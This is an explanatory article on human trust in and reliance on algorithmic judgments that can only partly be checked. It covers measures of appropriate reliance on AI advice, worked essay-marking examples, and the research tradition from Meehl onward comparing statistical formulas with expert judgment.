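# How much people trust algorithmic judgments they can only partly check

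## Trust, reliance and calibration: what the words mean and how they are measured

An algorithmic judgment is a score, label, prediction or verdict that a formula or model produces about a particular case. Examples include a credit score, a risk estimate for a defendant who wants bail, a cancer warning on a scan, and a language model's mark for a school essay. Usually a person has to decide how far to rely on the judgment before anything is done about the case. Research on this question goes back to the 1950s, when psychologists began to compare clinicians' predictions with those of simple equations. Engineers later studied it in autopilots and control rooms, and much of the current work concerns advice from AI systems.

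The sensible aim is *calibrated reliance*, which means relying on the algorithm only when it is more likely to be right than one's own judgment. People over-rely when they adopt a wrong judgment that they would have done better without, and under-rely when they reject or discount a right one. An observer who knew all the correct answers could tell which had happened, but outside the laboratory those answers are seldom all available. People learn the truth about some cases, or about part of each case, or a year too late, and they have to decide from that how much weight to give the algorithm.

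### A marker, a machine and 1,000 essays

Suppose a machine grades 1,000 student essays pass or fail, and one human marker is responsible for the results. She has time to re-mark 50 of the essays.

Her sample of fifty essays is 5% of the thousand in the pile. If the machine gets 90% of its marks right, she can expect about five errors in her sample and about 95 in the essays she never opens. How many essays she should check depends on how rare the errors are and how serious each one is. Checking all thousand would defeat the purpose of using the machine, because at ten minutes an essay it would take about 167 hours, compared with a little over eight for the fifty.

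The marker can discover only some of the machine's errors from what happens later. Suppose a pass admits a student to an advanced course. By the end of the year, she can see which of the admitted students coped, but not how the failed students would have done, so she can't tell from these results which students the machine wrongly failed. Researchers call this selective feedback. Even the feedback she does get arrives after the machine has already graded the next cohort.

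Some parts of a single essay are easier for her to check than others. She can confirm in a minute that the essay is over length or that a quotation is genuine, but she has to read the whole essay to judge whether the argument deserved a pass. The same difficulty is sharper in legal work. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, a study of the New York courts' rules on AI, separates errors of commission from errors of omission. A lawyer can catch a fabricated citation by looking it up in a legal database. If the tool missed a controlling precedent, nothing on the page shows the omission, and the lawyer can find it only by redoing the research the tool was supposed to do.

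All of these judgments are *partly checkable*, meaning that people can check only some cases or some aspects, can check only after a delay, or lack the time or money to check everything. In practice these limits occur together, and the marker with 50 re-marks faces all four.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

For the 950 essays she does not read, the marker has to fall back on what is usually called trust. Most later work takes its vocabulary from Lee and See's (2004) review, *Trust in Automation*, which says that trust takes the place of supervision when monitoring is impractical. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is exposed to the consequences. They define reliance as behaviour. The marker trusts the machine if she thinks it dependable, and relies on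 it if she lets its mark stand or moves her own mark towards it.

Lee and See drew this distinction because earlier research had used "trust" for beliefs, attitudes, intentions and actions alike, and had produced findings that seemed to conflict. They adopted a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Any of these steps can fail. For example, an operator may trust a piece of automation and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

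Reliance without trust is just as common. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, describe a client who does not trust the bank's adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, argue that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, since time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do.

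Lee and See open with cases in which people trusted automation too much or too little. Pilots who trusted an autopilot did not take manual control as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Lee and See use three terms to describe such mismatches between trust and what a system can do.

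*Calibration* is how closely a person's trust matches the system's capability. If the essay machine is right 90% of the time and the marker estimates its accuracy at about 90%, her trust is well calibrated. If she estimates 99%, she overtrusts it; if she estimates 60%, she distrusts it.

*Resolution* is how precisely trust reflects differences in capability. Suppose the exam board swaps in a machine that is right only 70% of the time, and the marker, after working with it for a while, lowers her estimate from 90% to 85%. This is poor resolution, because a large change in capability has produced only a small change in trust.

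*Specificity* is how far trust attaches to particular parts or functions of the system instead of to the system as a whole. Suppose 800 of the essays are short and descriptive, and the machine gets 97% of them right. The other 200 are long and argumentative, and it gets 62% of them right. It makes 24 errors on the short essays and 76 on the long ones, so it is right 90% of the time overall. A marker who assumes 90% accuracy for every essay is perfectly calibrated on average, but she trusts the machine too little on the short essays and far too much on the long ones.

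### First answer, advice, final answer

Lee and See mostly treat reliance as all or nothing, though they concede that in practice people rely by degrees. Psychologists who study how people take advice from each other measure those degrees with *judge-advisor* experiments, which AI researchers have adopted. The participant, who plays the judge, answers a question alone, receives advice, and then gives a final answer. Without the first answer, the experimenter could not tell whether a participant whose final answer agrees with the advice was influenced by it.

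Where answers are numbers, the standard measure is the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose the marker scores an essay out of 100 instead of pass or fail. She gives it 60, sees that the machine gave it 80, and settles on 65. Her weight of advice is (65 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.25, meaning she moved a quarter of the way to the machine's score. A weight of 0 means she ignored the machine, 1 means she adopted its score, and 0.5 means she averaged the two scores. Averaging is a useful benchmark because, if marker and machine are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, the average has half the expected squared error of either score.

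The weight of advice has two limitations. When the first answer equals the advice, the denominator is zero, so cases in which the marker and the machine already agree are excluded. The formula also doesn't include the correct answer. If the essay deserved 62, the marker began two points too low and ended three points too high, and a weight of 0.1 would have given the right mark. If it deserved 80, her weight of 0.25 was far too small. The measure therefore shows how much people rely on advice, but we can't tell whether they rely on it at the right times without knowing the correct answers.

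### Two rates instead of one

For questions with right and wrong answers, Schemmer and colleagues designed a measure of reliance that takes into account which answers are right. Earlier studies had usually counted how often people followed right advice and how often they rejected wrong advice. Those counts can include cases where the person already agreed with the advice. If a marker has decided on a pass before seeing that the machine also awards one, her final pass looks like reliance, though she would have given it anyway.

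So they keep only the cases in which the first answer and the advice differ and one of the two is right. From these they calculate two rates:

- *Relative AI reliance*: of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right, the share in which the person switched to the advice.
- *Relative self-reliance*: of the cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person held on to the right answer.

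Both rates run from 0 to 1, and a person who scored 1 on both would always tell good advice from bad. The table compares this scoring with the older method for all eight combinations. It is based on a comparison in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), which reviewed 22 experiments. Ten scored decisions the older way, ten used the two rates, and two used a third scheme, based on whether the technology's influence on the person did good or harm.

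| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Older scoring | Two-rate scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | left out |
| wrong | wrong | right | appropriate | left out |
| wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance | under-reliance |
| wrong | right | right | appropriate | correct AI reliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | over-reliance |
| right | wrong | right | appropriate | correct self-reliance |
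| right | right | wrong | under-reliance | left out |
| right | right | right | appropriate | left out |

The choice of scoring matters for the case in the top row, where a marker would have failed a good essay on her own and then sees that the machine failed it too. The older scoring counts her as over-reliant even though the machine did not change her decision. Leaving the case out fits the idea that over-reliance is harm the person would otherwise have avoided. However, *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. A machine that agrees with a marker may therefore stop her from catching her own mistake, and the two rates do not measure that effect.

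Schemmer and colleagues tried the measure on 200 people recruited online, who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from deceptive ones. A text classifier with 86% accuracy gave them advice, but the researchers picked each participant's sixteen reviews so that exactly half of the advice was wrong. Participants had a general idea of how the classifier worked but were not told its accuracy, and they got no feedback after two practice reviews. Half of them also saw an explanation in the form of highlighted words.

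Without explanations, participants switched to correct advice in 29.6% of the cases where they should have, and kept their own correct answer despite wrong advice in 71.9%. With explanations, the first rate rose to 38.9%, a difference at the conventional threshold of statistical significance (p = 0.05), and the second fell slightly to 69.5%. Trust ratings were nearly the same, at 4.45 out of 7 without explanations and 4.40 with them. If behaviour did change, a trust questionnaire would have missed it.

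Schemmer and colleagues take the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but it looks much more like a general reluctance to switch. A participant who ignored the content and switched in a random 30% of disagreements would adopt right advice 30% of the time and reject wrong advice 70% of the time. The two rates add up to 100% for anyone who switches at random. The group without explanations scored 29.6% and 71.9%, a total of 101.5%. The group with explanations reached 108.3%, but with a standard error of about three points on each rate, that is only a hint that they could tell right advice from wrong. The final answers are consistent with this, with 53.9% right without explanations and 56.3% with them, neither clearly better than what the participants managed alone.

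Measuring separately how often people follow right advice and how often they reject wrong advice also shows trade-offs that a single score would hide. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that used examples made people more likely to adopt right advice than explanations that weighed individual features did. But they also lowered people's resistance to wrong advice, by between 1 and 25 percent compared with no explanation, which is what one would expect if examples persuade people whether or not the advice is right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 points under one way of presenting the advice and 3.8 under another. Yet people overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, no measurable difference, and the paper warns against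 reading the overall gain as evidence that people got better at telling right advice from wrong. When most of the advice is right, people can raise their score by following more of it.

The judge-advisor design also has weaknesses. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that in many real settings nobody makes an independent decision before seeing the machine's output, and that people who have committed to a first answer may anchor on it. An essay marker, for example, will often see the machine's mark and the essay together. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 asked for a first answer, and 20 used people with no particular expertise in the task. Most of the evidence therefore comes from novices who answer before seeing the machine's output, whereas the people whose job is to check that output are mostly experts who see it before they decide.

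### Why matching trust to accuracy is not enough

For example, a reviewer who works in that second way might be given 100 pass/fail marks, of which 90 are right. She accepts 81 of the right marks and 7 of the wrong ones, and overrides the rest.

| | Machine's mark right (90) | Machine's mark wrong (10) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepts (88) | 81, final mark right | 7, final mark wrong |
| Reviewer overrides (12) | 9, final mark wrong | 3, final mark right |

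The machine is right 90% of the time and she accepts 88% of its marks, so she is only two points off if trust should match accuracy. But her review made the final marks less accurate. She corrected three wrong marks and changed nine right ones to wrong, which left 81 + 3 = 84 right. If she had let every mark stand, 90 would have been right. Accepting every output without review is the baseline known as *deference*, and any review should beat it.

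Schoeffer and colleagues calculate how much the final accuracy can vary at a given acceptance rate. If the machine's accuracy is *p* and the reviewer accepts a share *a* of its marks, the final accuracy can lie anywhere from *a* + *p* − 1 to 1 + *a* − *p*, as long as *a* is higher than 1 − *p* and no higher than *p*. With *p* at 0.90 and *a* at 0.88, the range is 78% to 98%. At the top, her twelve overrides would correct all ten errors and spoil only two good marks, while at the bottom all twelve would spoil good marks. Under their framework, a reviewer who overrides more than 20 of these 100 marks cannot be more accurate than one who accepts them all, however well she chooses.

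The reviewer can tell right marks from wrong ones to some extent, since she accepted 90% of the right marks and only 70% of the wrong ones. Her final accuracy was 84%, whereas overriding the same 12% of marks at random would give an expected accuracy of 0.88 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.10, or 80.4%. She still fell short of the machine's 90% because wrong marks are scarce. Only a quarter of her overrides changed a wrong mark, and on a pass/fail scale overriding raises accuracy only when more than half do. If she had accepted two more of the right marks, her acceptance rate would have matched the machine's accuracy of 90%, but her final accuracy would have been only 86%.

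She cannot tell cases apart, an ability closer to Lee and See's specificity than to their calibration. Even if her overall estimate of the machine were flawless, the result would still be worse than doing nothing. In the example of the short and long essays, knowing where the machine is more likely to err would help her find more errors. Re-marking 50 of the 1,000 essays at random would turn up about five errors, while re-marking 50 of the long argumentative ones would turn up about 19, assuming her own marking is sound.

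Judging case by case whether to follow a machine helps only if its errors have a pattern. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which a person can learn to recognise, from random ones, which nobody can. If all of the machine's errors were random, the best policy would be to always follow it if it were better than the person on average, and never if it were worse.

Williams describes two rates that suit a reviewer who never gives a first answer: how often she accepts right output and how often she catches wrong output. For the reviewer above, these are 90% and 30%, and Williams regards the second as the critical one for lawyers. The reviewer can't calculate this second rate from her own records alone, because she caught only three of the ten errors and nobody rechecked the seven wrong marks she accepted. An experimenter can count those seven with an answer key, but a real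 marker with 950 unread essays has no key, and catch rates of 30% and 90% can feel much the same to her.

### Whether "trust" adds anything

If the outcome depends on what people do in each case, why measure trust at all? Benk and Sokol (2026) raise this question in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*. They accept that calibrated trust and appropriate reliance are different concepts, but observe that researchers measure them in largely the same way, by counting how often people agree with the machine and follow it. A typical test of whether trust is appropriate varies the quality of the system and records reliance, without measuring trust separately.

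Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, say that no definitive measure of people's inner trust exists, so they use reliance in its place. Their "trust calibration distance" is the total reward that the best possible decisions would have earned, minus the reward that the actual decisions earned. At one point per correct mark, the reviewer with 84 right marks out of 100 has a distance of 16, while deferring to the machine would have given a distance of 10. This is a good measure of lost accuracy, but it doesn't capture inner trust, because a reviewer who admires the machine and one who detests it get the same score if their final marks agree.

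Some fields do without trust as an attitude. Williams notes that the documents that impose duties on New York lawyers hardly mention trust, which makes sense because law regulates conduct. In a 2024 ethics opinion, the American Bar Association instead ties the amount of checking to the tool and the task. Williams sets trust aside but keeps the word "calibration" for the match between a lawyer's confidence and what a tool can do.

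Benk and Sokol also object that calibration presupposes someone who knows which outputs are correct, since it compares perceived with actual trustworthiness. They accept this assumption for well-defined problems but doubt it for ill-defined ones, where the goals themselves may be unsettled. Essay marking falls somewhere in between. A re-mark is one more judgment, and when the marker and the machine disagree about a borderline pass, there may be no fact that settles it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* makes a similar observation about personal and moral advice, which may have no single correct answer. This is a real limit, but it applies more widely than Benk and Sokol suggest, because measuring relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance also requires known correct answers.

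The best reason to measure trust separately is that it may predict things a tally of past decisions leaves out, such as whether the marker will use the machine next year and how many of her fifty re-marks she will do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) provides some evidence for this. It compared how far people reported relying on an AI system with what they actually did. Self-reports correlated with following the advice at r = 0.425, which accounts for about 18% of the variation between people. People who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying on the system less, while people who made more use of the AI's own explanations reported relying on it more (r = 0.26). The attitude people reported was therefore related to where they looked, which matters a great deal when they can check only a little.

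The evidence is still thin. More than four fifths of the variation in following advice remains unexplained, and a correlation within one experiment leaves open whether a sceptical attitude sends people to the evidence or the evidence makes them sceptical. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) treats trust as a signal that a system could act on during a task. Its hypothesis is that showing supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low will reduce under-reliance without an equal rise in over-reliance. This idea makes sense only if researchers can measure trust separately from the decision it is supposed to influence, by asking people about it rather than inferring it from their agreement with the machine. It would also require studies that follow the same people for longer than a single session. Raees and Papangelis found few such studies, as most experiments score each decision on its own and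 do not track how reliance develops.

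## Why formulas tend to predict better than experts

The reviewer whose changes lowered the accuracy of 100 essay marks from 90% to 84% would have done better to accept them all. Psychologists began studying how common her situation is long before machines could mark essays. They compared experts' predictions with those of simple formulas, some of them just tallies a clerk could do by hand, and the experts were rarely more accurate.

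### Meehl's question

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, asked in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* whether experts or fixed rules predict better from the same data. The data might be a file on a patient, a prisoner or a college applicant, with test scores, interview notes and facts about the person's life. In *clinical prediction*, an expert thinks about the file, perhaps discusses it with colleagues, and reaches a conclusion. In *statistical prediction*, a fixed rule such as an equation or a table produces the conclusion, so anyone who applies the rule to the same file gets the same answer.

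His question is how to combine the data, whoever collects them. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, point out that a formula can include a nurse's note that a patient was "withdrawn", or a psychiatrist's impression, once someone has coded it. They describe a 1941 scale for predicting how people with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Some of its 30 items were speculative, such as whether the patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. The scale still predicted the response correctly for roughly 81% of 343 patients, compared with about 45% for the hospital's psychiatrists.

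*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes a study of Hodgkin's disease, then a fatal cancer. Pathologists rated biopsy slides on nine features and then rated each slide's overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the nine feature ratings predicted survival modestly well. The pathologists had noticed useful information in the slides but lost it when they combined their observations into an overall rating.

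A fair comparison gives the expert and the formula the same data, and tests the formula on cases other than those used to set its weights, because some of its apparent accuracy on those cases would be luck. Researchers have often given the experts more data. In a study of 162 students who entered the University of Minnesota in 1939, a clerk put each student's high-school rank and aptitude score into an equation. The university's counsellors had both numbers, plus interest and personality tests, an eight-page form and an interview. Despite this extra information, they predicted first-term grades no better than the equation did. Extracts from Meehl's book in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* give the results as correlations, where 0 means that predictions are no guide to the outcome and 1 means that they track it perfectly. For women, the counsellors' predictions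 correlated 0.69 with grades and the equation's 0.70. For men, the figures were 0.35 and 0.45, a gap that Meehl did not count as significant in 1954, though Grove and Meehl later did.

### What the comparisons found

In 1954, Meehl counted between 16 and 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of a formula. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinician or better. He was cautious about generalizing the result, because nearly all the studies involved predicting success in education or training, reoffending, or recovery from a major psychosis.

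The best-known later review is much broader. Grove and four colleagues published it in full in 2000, and Grove and Meehl summarise it. The reviewers looked for studies in English since the 1920s that predicted human behaviour or health and measured the accuracy of formulas and experts on the same people. They found 136 studies containing 617 comparisons, on subjects from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy. They took the median difference in accuracy for each study and counted it as a tie unless the difference was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. Formulas did better in 64 studies and experts in 8, and the other 64 were ties. On average, formulas were about 10% more accurate, and depending on the analysis, they were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies.

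Formulas seldom did worse than experts, but in nearly half of the studies they did not clearly do better either. The formula never had more data than the expert, and in most studies it had less. The eight studies in which experts did better had no field or profession in common, and Grove and Meehl attributed these results to chance and to the experts' additional information. The experts' experience and training made little or no difference to how well they did against the formula.

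Reviews of narrower fields also found that formulas predicted better, though by different amounts. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006) covers 67 studies of mental health practitioners from 56 years of research. In the most stringent studies, statistical methods were 13% more accurate, and the advantage varied with the type of prediction, the setting and the formula. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) combines 25 samples from 17 studies of hiring and university admissions. The table gives the average correlation between prediction and outcome.

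| Outcome | Formula | Expert judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grade point average | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic measures, such as finishing a degree | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The formulas accounted for about 19% of the differences in people's job performance, and the experts for about 8%. The formula had the higher observed correlation in 24 of the 25 samples, and the exception had only 38 students. When Kuncel and colleagues applied their strictest correction for luck in fitting the formulas, the advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes but did not reverse.

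*A meta-analysis of the relationship between individual assessments and job performance* (2015) found that experts' recommendations were still useful. It covers 39 studies in which an assessor used several methods to evaluate a candidate and then formed an overall view. The comparisons with formulas suggest that employers could make better predictions from the same information.

### What inconsistency costs

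Experts lose some of this information because they weigh the same fact differently from case to case. An assessor may give past achievements a lot of weight for one candidate and little for the next. This does no harm if the assessor has noticed something that makes achievements more informative about the first candidate, but changing the weights for no good reason only adds error.

Suppose an admissions tutor predicts students' first-year marks from a school mark and a test score, both out of 100. On average she weights the two equally, but the weight she puts on the school mark is 80% for some applicants and only 20% for others. The steady rule in the table uses her average weights for every applicant.

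| Applicant | School mark | Test score | Her weight on school mark | Her prediction | Steady rule | Actual mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 | 80% | 76 | 70 | 67 |
| B | 50 | 70 | 80% | 54 | 60 | 64 |
| C | 70 | 50 | 20% | 54 | 60 | 58 |
| D | 60 | 80 | 20% | 76 | 70 | 75 |

Her predictions are off by 6 marks on average, while the steady rule's are off by 3.5. She is more accurate than the rule for applicant D, whose case she might well remember, and less accurate for the other three. The rule contains no knowledge about students that she lacks. Her shifting weights moved each prediction 6 marks up or down, regardless of how the students turned out. Removing those shifts cut her average squared error by 36, the square of 6, from 49.5 to 13.5.

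The same calculation works for correlations. If the tutor's average policy would correlate 0.50 with the outcome, her actual predictions correlate 0.70 with that policy, and her departures from it don't help predict the outcome, then her predictions will correlate 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.35 with the outcome.

Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, tested this idea with clinicians. He built a mathematical model of each clinician's judgments in a diagnostic task, so any accuracy the model had came from that clinician. The models were still generally more accurate than the clinicians, even when Goldberg built them from a small set of cases and tested models and clinicians on new ones.

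Goldberg's result suggests that clinicians don't depart from their usual policy mainly for good reasons. Later researchers checked this by splitting judgments into a part that a weighted sum of the facts can reproduce, a consistent part that no such sum can reproduce, and random variation. Intuition about unusual combinations of facts should appear in the second part. According to Dawes and colleagues, only the weighted sum consistently correlates with outcomes. Kuncel and colleagues likewise report that the insight experts add beyond it is typically zero or very small.

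If formulas predict better mainly because they are consistent, their exact weights shouldn't matter much. Dawes (1979), in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, examined formulas whose weights came from intuition, imitating a judge, or counting every factor equally. Even these did better than clinical intuition at predicting a numerical outcome, such as a grade average, from numerical facts.

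The reason is largely arithmetical. When two facts measured on the same scale correlate 0.5 with each other, a rule that gives the first double weight produces scores that correlate 0.98 with those from a rule that weights them equally. The two rules therefore put people in nearly the same order. It matters more that each fact counts in the right direction. Weights still make some difference. In the review of 136 studies, formulas with fitted weights did best, while unweighted sums of raw scores did less well. But in a sum of raw scores, a test marked out of 800 counts far more than a rating out of 5, so the facts aren't weighted equally.

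### The Pennsylvania parole board

Dawes and colleagues open with a field study of parole in Pennsylvania. An interviewer met each prisoner, read the earlier reports, rated the risks and made a recommendation. Interviewers saw 1,035 prisoners between October 1977 and May 1978. The parole board made final decisions in 743 cases, granted parole in 84.7% of them, and followed the interviewer's recommendation in all but one.

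About a quarter of the parolees failed within a year, for example by committing a crime, absconding or breaking the terms of their release. None of the interviewers' ratings predicted any outcome, and the highest correlation was 0.06. A formula reached 0.22 using only the type of offence, the number of convictions and the number of recent violations of prison rules, all of which the interviewers also had. Among parolees convicted of new offences, the seriousness of the crime correlated 0.27 with the interviewers' ratings of how violent the person might be, and 0.45 with whether the person had used heroin.

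A correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in outcomes, so the formula was a poor guide to any one prisoner. It predicted better than the interviewers because their ratings were almost unrelated to the outcomes.

Selective feedback limits what the study can show. Researchers could follow only the people whom the board released, not the roughly 114 it refused, and the interviewers may have correctly picked out the worst risks. Dawes and colleagues reply, correctly, that critics offer such explanations without data, but nobody could collect data on how the refused prisoners would have done on parole. By a rough calculation, if the board had refused exactly the lowest-rated 15%, the standard statistical correction for the missing cases would raise the interviewers' 0.06 to only about 0.08. This assumes that ratings and outcomes had the same relationship among the refused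 prisoners as among the released ones, which nobody could check.

### The argument for deferring to the formula

These results suggest that the person responsible for a decision should accept the formula's output in every case. The argument needs four premises:

1. The formula is more accurate on average than the person.
2. The new case is of the same kind as the cases on which researchers tested the formula.
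3. The outcome they measured is the one that matters.
4. Nobody has a better way to use the formula selectively, following it in some cases and departing from it in others.

If all four hold, a person who reviews the formula's output cannot expect to improve it. Clinicians have objected to each of them.

A clinician can accept that formulas predict better on average and still believe that she is an exception. Grove and Meehl answer that she needs a record of her own predictions to show it. Some people in any group will look good by luck, and even the best clinicians in these studies usually only matched the formula. In one study from Meehl's book, 14 counsellors predicted the grades of 543 students. Eleven were less accurate than the equation, and the three who were more accurate did not beat it by a significant margin. Asking for a record is fair, but few experts can provide one. Dawes and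 colleagues doubt that many psychologists check years later whether their prognoses were right.

The case for experts is stronger when they know things the formula leaves out. In one study of intensive care, a doctor who had examined the patients predicted outcomes better than a standard scoring system. A later version of the system predicted survival better than doctors did. The claim that formulas predict better than experts may therefore hold for one version of a formula but not an earlier one, and anyone who relies on it has to know which formula and which experts the evidence compared.

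When a formula and an expert predict equally well, Grove and Meehl count the tie in the formula's favor because it usually costs less. Meehl once calculated that a hospital case conference cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula under supervision. But they admit that the formula is sometimes more expensive. In the 1990s, a commercial computer report on a personality test cost about $30, while a clinician paid $30 an hour could interpret the same test in 10 to 40 minutes.

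Clinicians also object that a formula developed elsewhere may not suit their own patients. Grove and Meehl reply that a formula that is much more accurate than clinicians can lose some accuracy in a new clinic and still outperform them, and that clinicians also bring habits from wherever they trained. Clinicians who doubt a formula can test it by counting its correct and incorrect predictions over a few hundred local cases. People can also update formulas. In one study of 82 law schools, researchers adjusted each school's weights part of the way towards the average of all the schools. The adjusted weights generally predicted new students' performance better than either the school's own earlier weights or the overall average.

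This answer works well where people later learn the outcomes. It is weaker where they don't, because they can't count the formula's errors or update its weights. Weighting facts equally offers some protection against modest changes in how much a fact matters, but none if a good sign becomes a bad one. Kuncel and colleagues say that the research on hiring contains no example of such a reversal.

A more philosophical objection is that statistics describe groups, while the clinician deals with a unique person. Grove and Meehl ask the reader to imagine being forced to play Russian roulette with a choice of two revolvers, one with a single loaded chamber and the other with five. Nobody would call the odds irrelevant just because they will play only once. Grove and Meehl do concede that it is difficult to choose which group to use. A 75-year-old man's estimated chance of dying within a year depends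 on whether he is grouped with men his age, men with a damaged heart valve, or men who walk five miles a day. Each added fact makes the group more relevant but also smaller, and ten yes-or-no facts divide people into 1,024 groups.

Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, gives a modern justification of Meehl's result that requires only a few possible outcomes, machine-readable data, and scoring that judges predictions only on average. An example shows why these conditions favour a rule. Suppose 100 applicants have identical records and 70 of them will succeed. A rule that predicts success for everyone is right 70 times. A person who tries to pick out the 70 from these records alone can expect to be right about 49 of those who succeed and 9 of those who fail, or 58 in all. She could beat the rule only with information from outside the record.

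A formula can predict the recorded outcome well and still miss the outcome people care about. Most crimes never enter the official record, as Dawes and colleagues acknowledge, so a parole formula predicts only detected failures. The kind of error can also matter as well as the number. In a 1928 study of parole in Illinois, the sociologist Burgess counted how many of 21 factors were in a prisoner's favour and compared this tally with the forecasts of prison psychiatrists. Two of the psychiatrists were right in 85% and 80% of their predictions of success, compared with 76% for the tally, but in only 30% and 51% of their predictions of failure, compared with 69% for the tally. The psychiatrists could also set doubtful cases aside, which inflates their figures. Even so, a board that mainly feared releasing the wrong people would care most about the predictions of success, where the psychiatrists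 were slightly more accurate.

*A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) attributes differences between doctors and formulas mostly to the threshold each uses for a positive diagnosis. Which method is better then depends on how harmful a missed disease is compared with a false alarm, which overall accuracy does not take into account.

Clinicians also object that they predict only as a means of changing what happens to a patient. Grove and Meehl answer that choosing a treatment already involves predicting that it will work better than the alternatives. They are right, but treatment can also make a correct prediction look wrong. Staff on a psychiatric ward take precautions when they expect a patient to become violent, and if the precautions work, the prediction appears to have failed. Dawes and colleagues object that critics need a different excuse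 of this kind for each study. That is a persuasive defence of the literature as a whole, but someone who wants to use a particular formula on a particular ward still has to rule the problem out.

Many professionals say they use both formulas and their own judgment. Grove and Meehl reply that if an equation predicts an applicant will do well in dental school and the admissions committee predicts he will do badly, the committee still has to admit or reject him. Their argument holds for yes-or-no decisions, but numerical forecasts can be averaged. Dawes and colleagues mention a business study that recommended giving equal weight to the model's forecast and the manager's, in a setting where the managers had information the model lacked.

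Letting experts adjust a formula's predictions case by case has a worse record than using the formula alone. In one experiment, people had to pick which of two baseball players had won an award, knowing that the player on the higher-placed team had won 70% of the time. People who knew more about baseball did worse than those who knew less, apparently because they used the rule less often, and both groups would have scored higher by always following it. Clinicians given a rule that was 70% accurate at telling psychosis from neurosis were also less accurate than the rule. Dawes and colleagues admit that few studies have tested this arrangement, so the fourth premise has much less evidence than the first. Meehl made an exception for rare and decisive facts, such as a broken leg that will keep a regular filmgoer at home.

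Another option is to let the formula handle only the clear cases. Dawes found that a cut-off based on grades and test scores could have removed 55% of the applicants whom a graduate admissions committee at the University of Oregon considered and rejected, without removing anyone it accepted. The following year he told his colleagues that they would see only applicants above the cut-off, but secretly included some from below it who seemed to have special strengths. None of them was rated highly enough for any chance of admission. This shows that the cut-off could save the committee work without changing its decisions. Nobody learned how the rejected applicants would have done as students, so we can't tell whether those decisions were right.

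### Where there is no outcome to predict

Every comparison between formulas and experts needed a known outcome, such as a grade, a diagnosis or a new arrest, to score both. Grove and his colleagues left out studies that did not report accuracy as a number, so their review could not include judgments that nobody can score. The research therefore provides the least evidence about judgments with no agreed or observable answer.

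Part of essay marking is like this, because the only check on a mark for argument quality is another marker's opinion. A model of one marker would still be more consistent than she is, and it might agree more closely with her colleagues than she does. Goldberg could also call his models more accurate, because he had diagnoses to check them against.

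## When a person should overrule the algorithm

Meehl thought people should generally defer to a formula that predicts better than they do, but he also gave the best-known exception. In his example, a sociologist's equation gives Professor X an 84% chance of going to the cinema this Friday. The sociologist then learns that Professor X has just broken his leg and is in a hip cast, so anyone would now predict that he will stay at home.

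### The broken leg

Researchers leave facts like a broken leg out of the equation because each is too rare to include. Grove and Meehl concede that rarity is no reason to ignore such facts, since there may be so many different ones that together they affect a sizable share of cases.

They argue that the sociologist is right to overrule the formula because two things are almost certain. Anyone can see the cast, and everyone knows that a person immobilised in a hip cast does not go out to the cinema. Professionals who overrule a formula are rarely so sure of either the fact or its effect. A parole board member who thinks a prisoner has matured may be wrong about that, or about how much maturity reduces reoffending. An essay marker might have similarly strong grounds for overruling a formula if the scanned essay was missing its last page, but not if she only sensed that the writer was bright.

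People too often claim that a case is a rare exception that justifies overruling the formula, because they remember the overrides that prevented a mistake and forget the ones that caused one. Grove and Meehl point out that when an expert and a formula make the same yes-or-no prediction, they are equally accurate, so any difference in their overall accuracy comes from the cases where they disagree. Experts who were right in most of those cases would beat the formula overall, but studies comparing the two show that experts seldom do.

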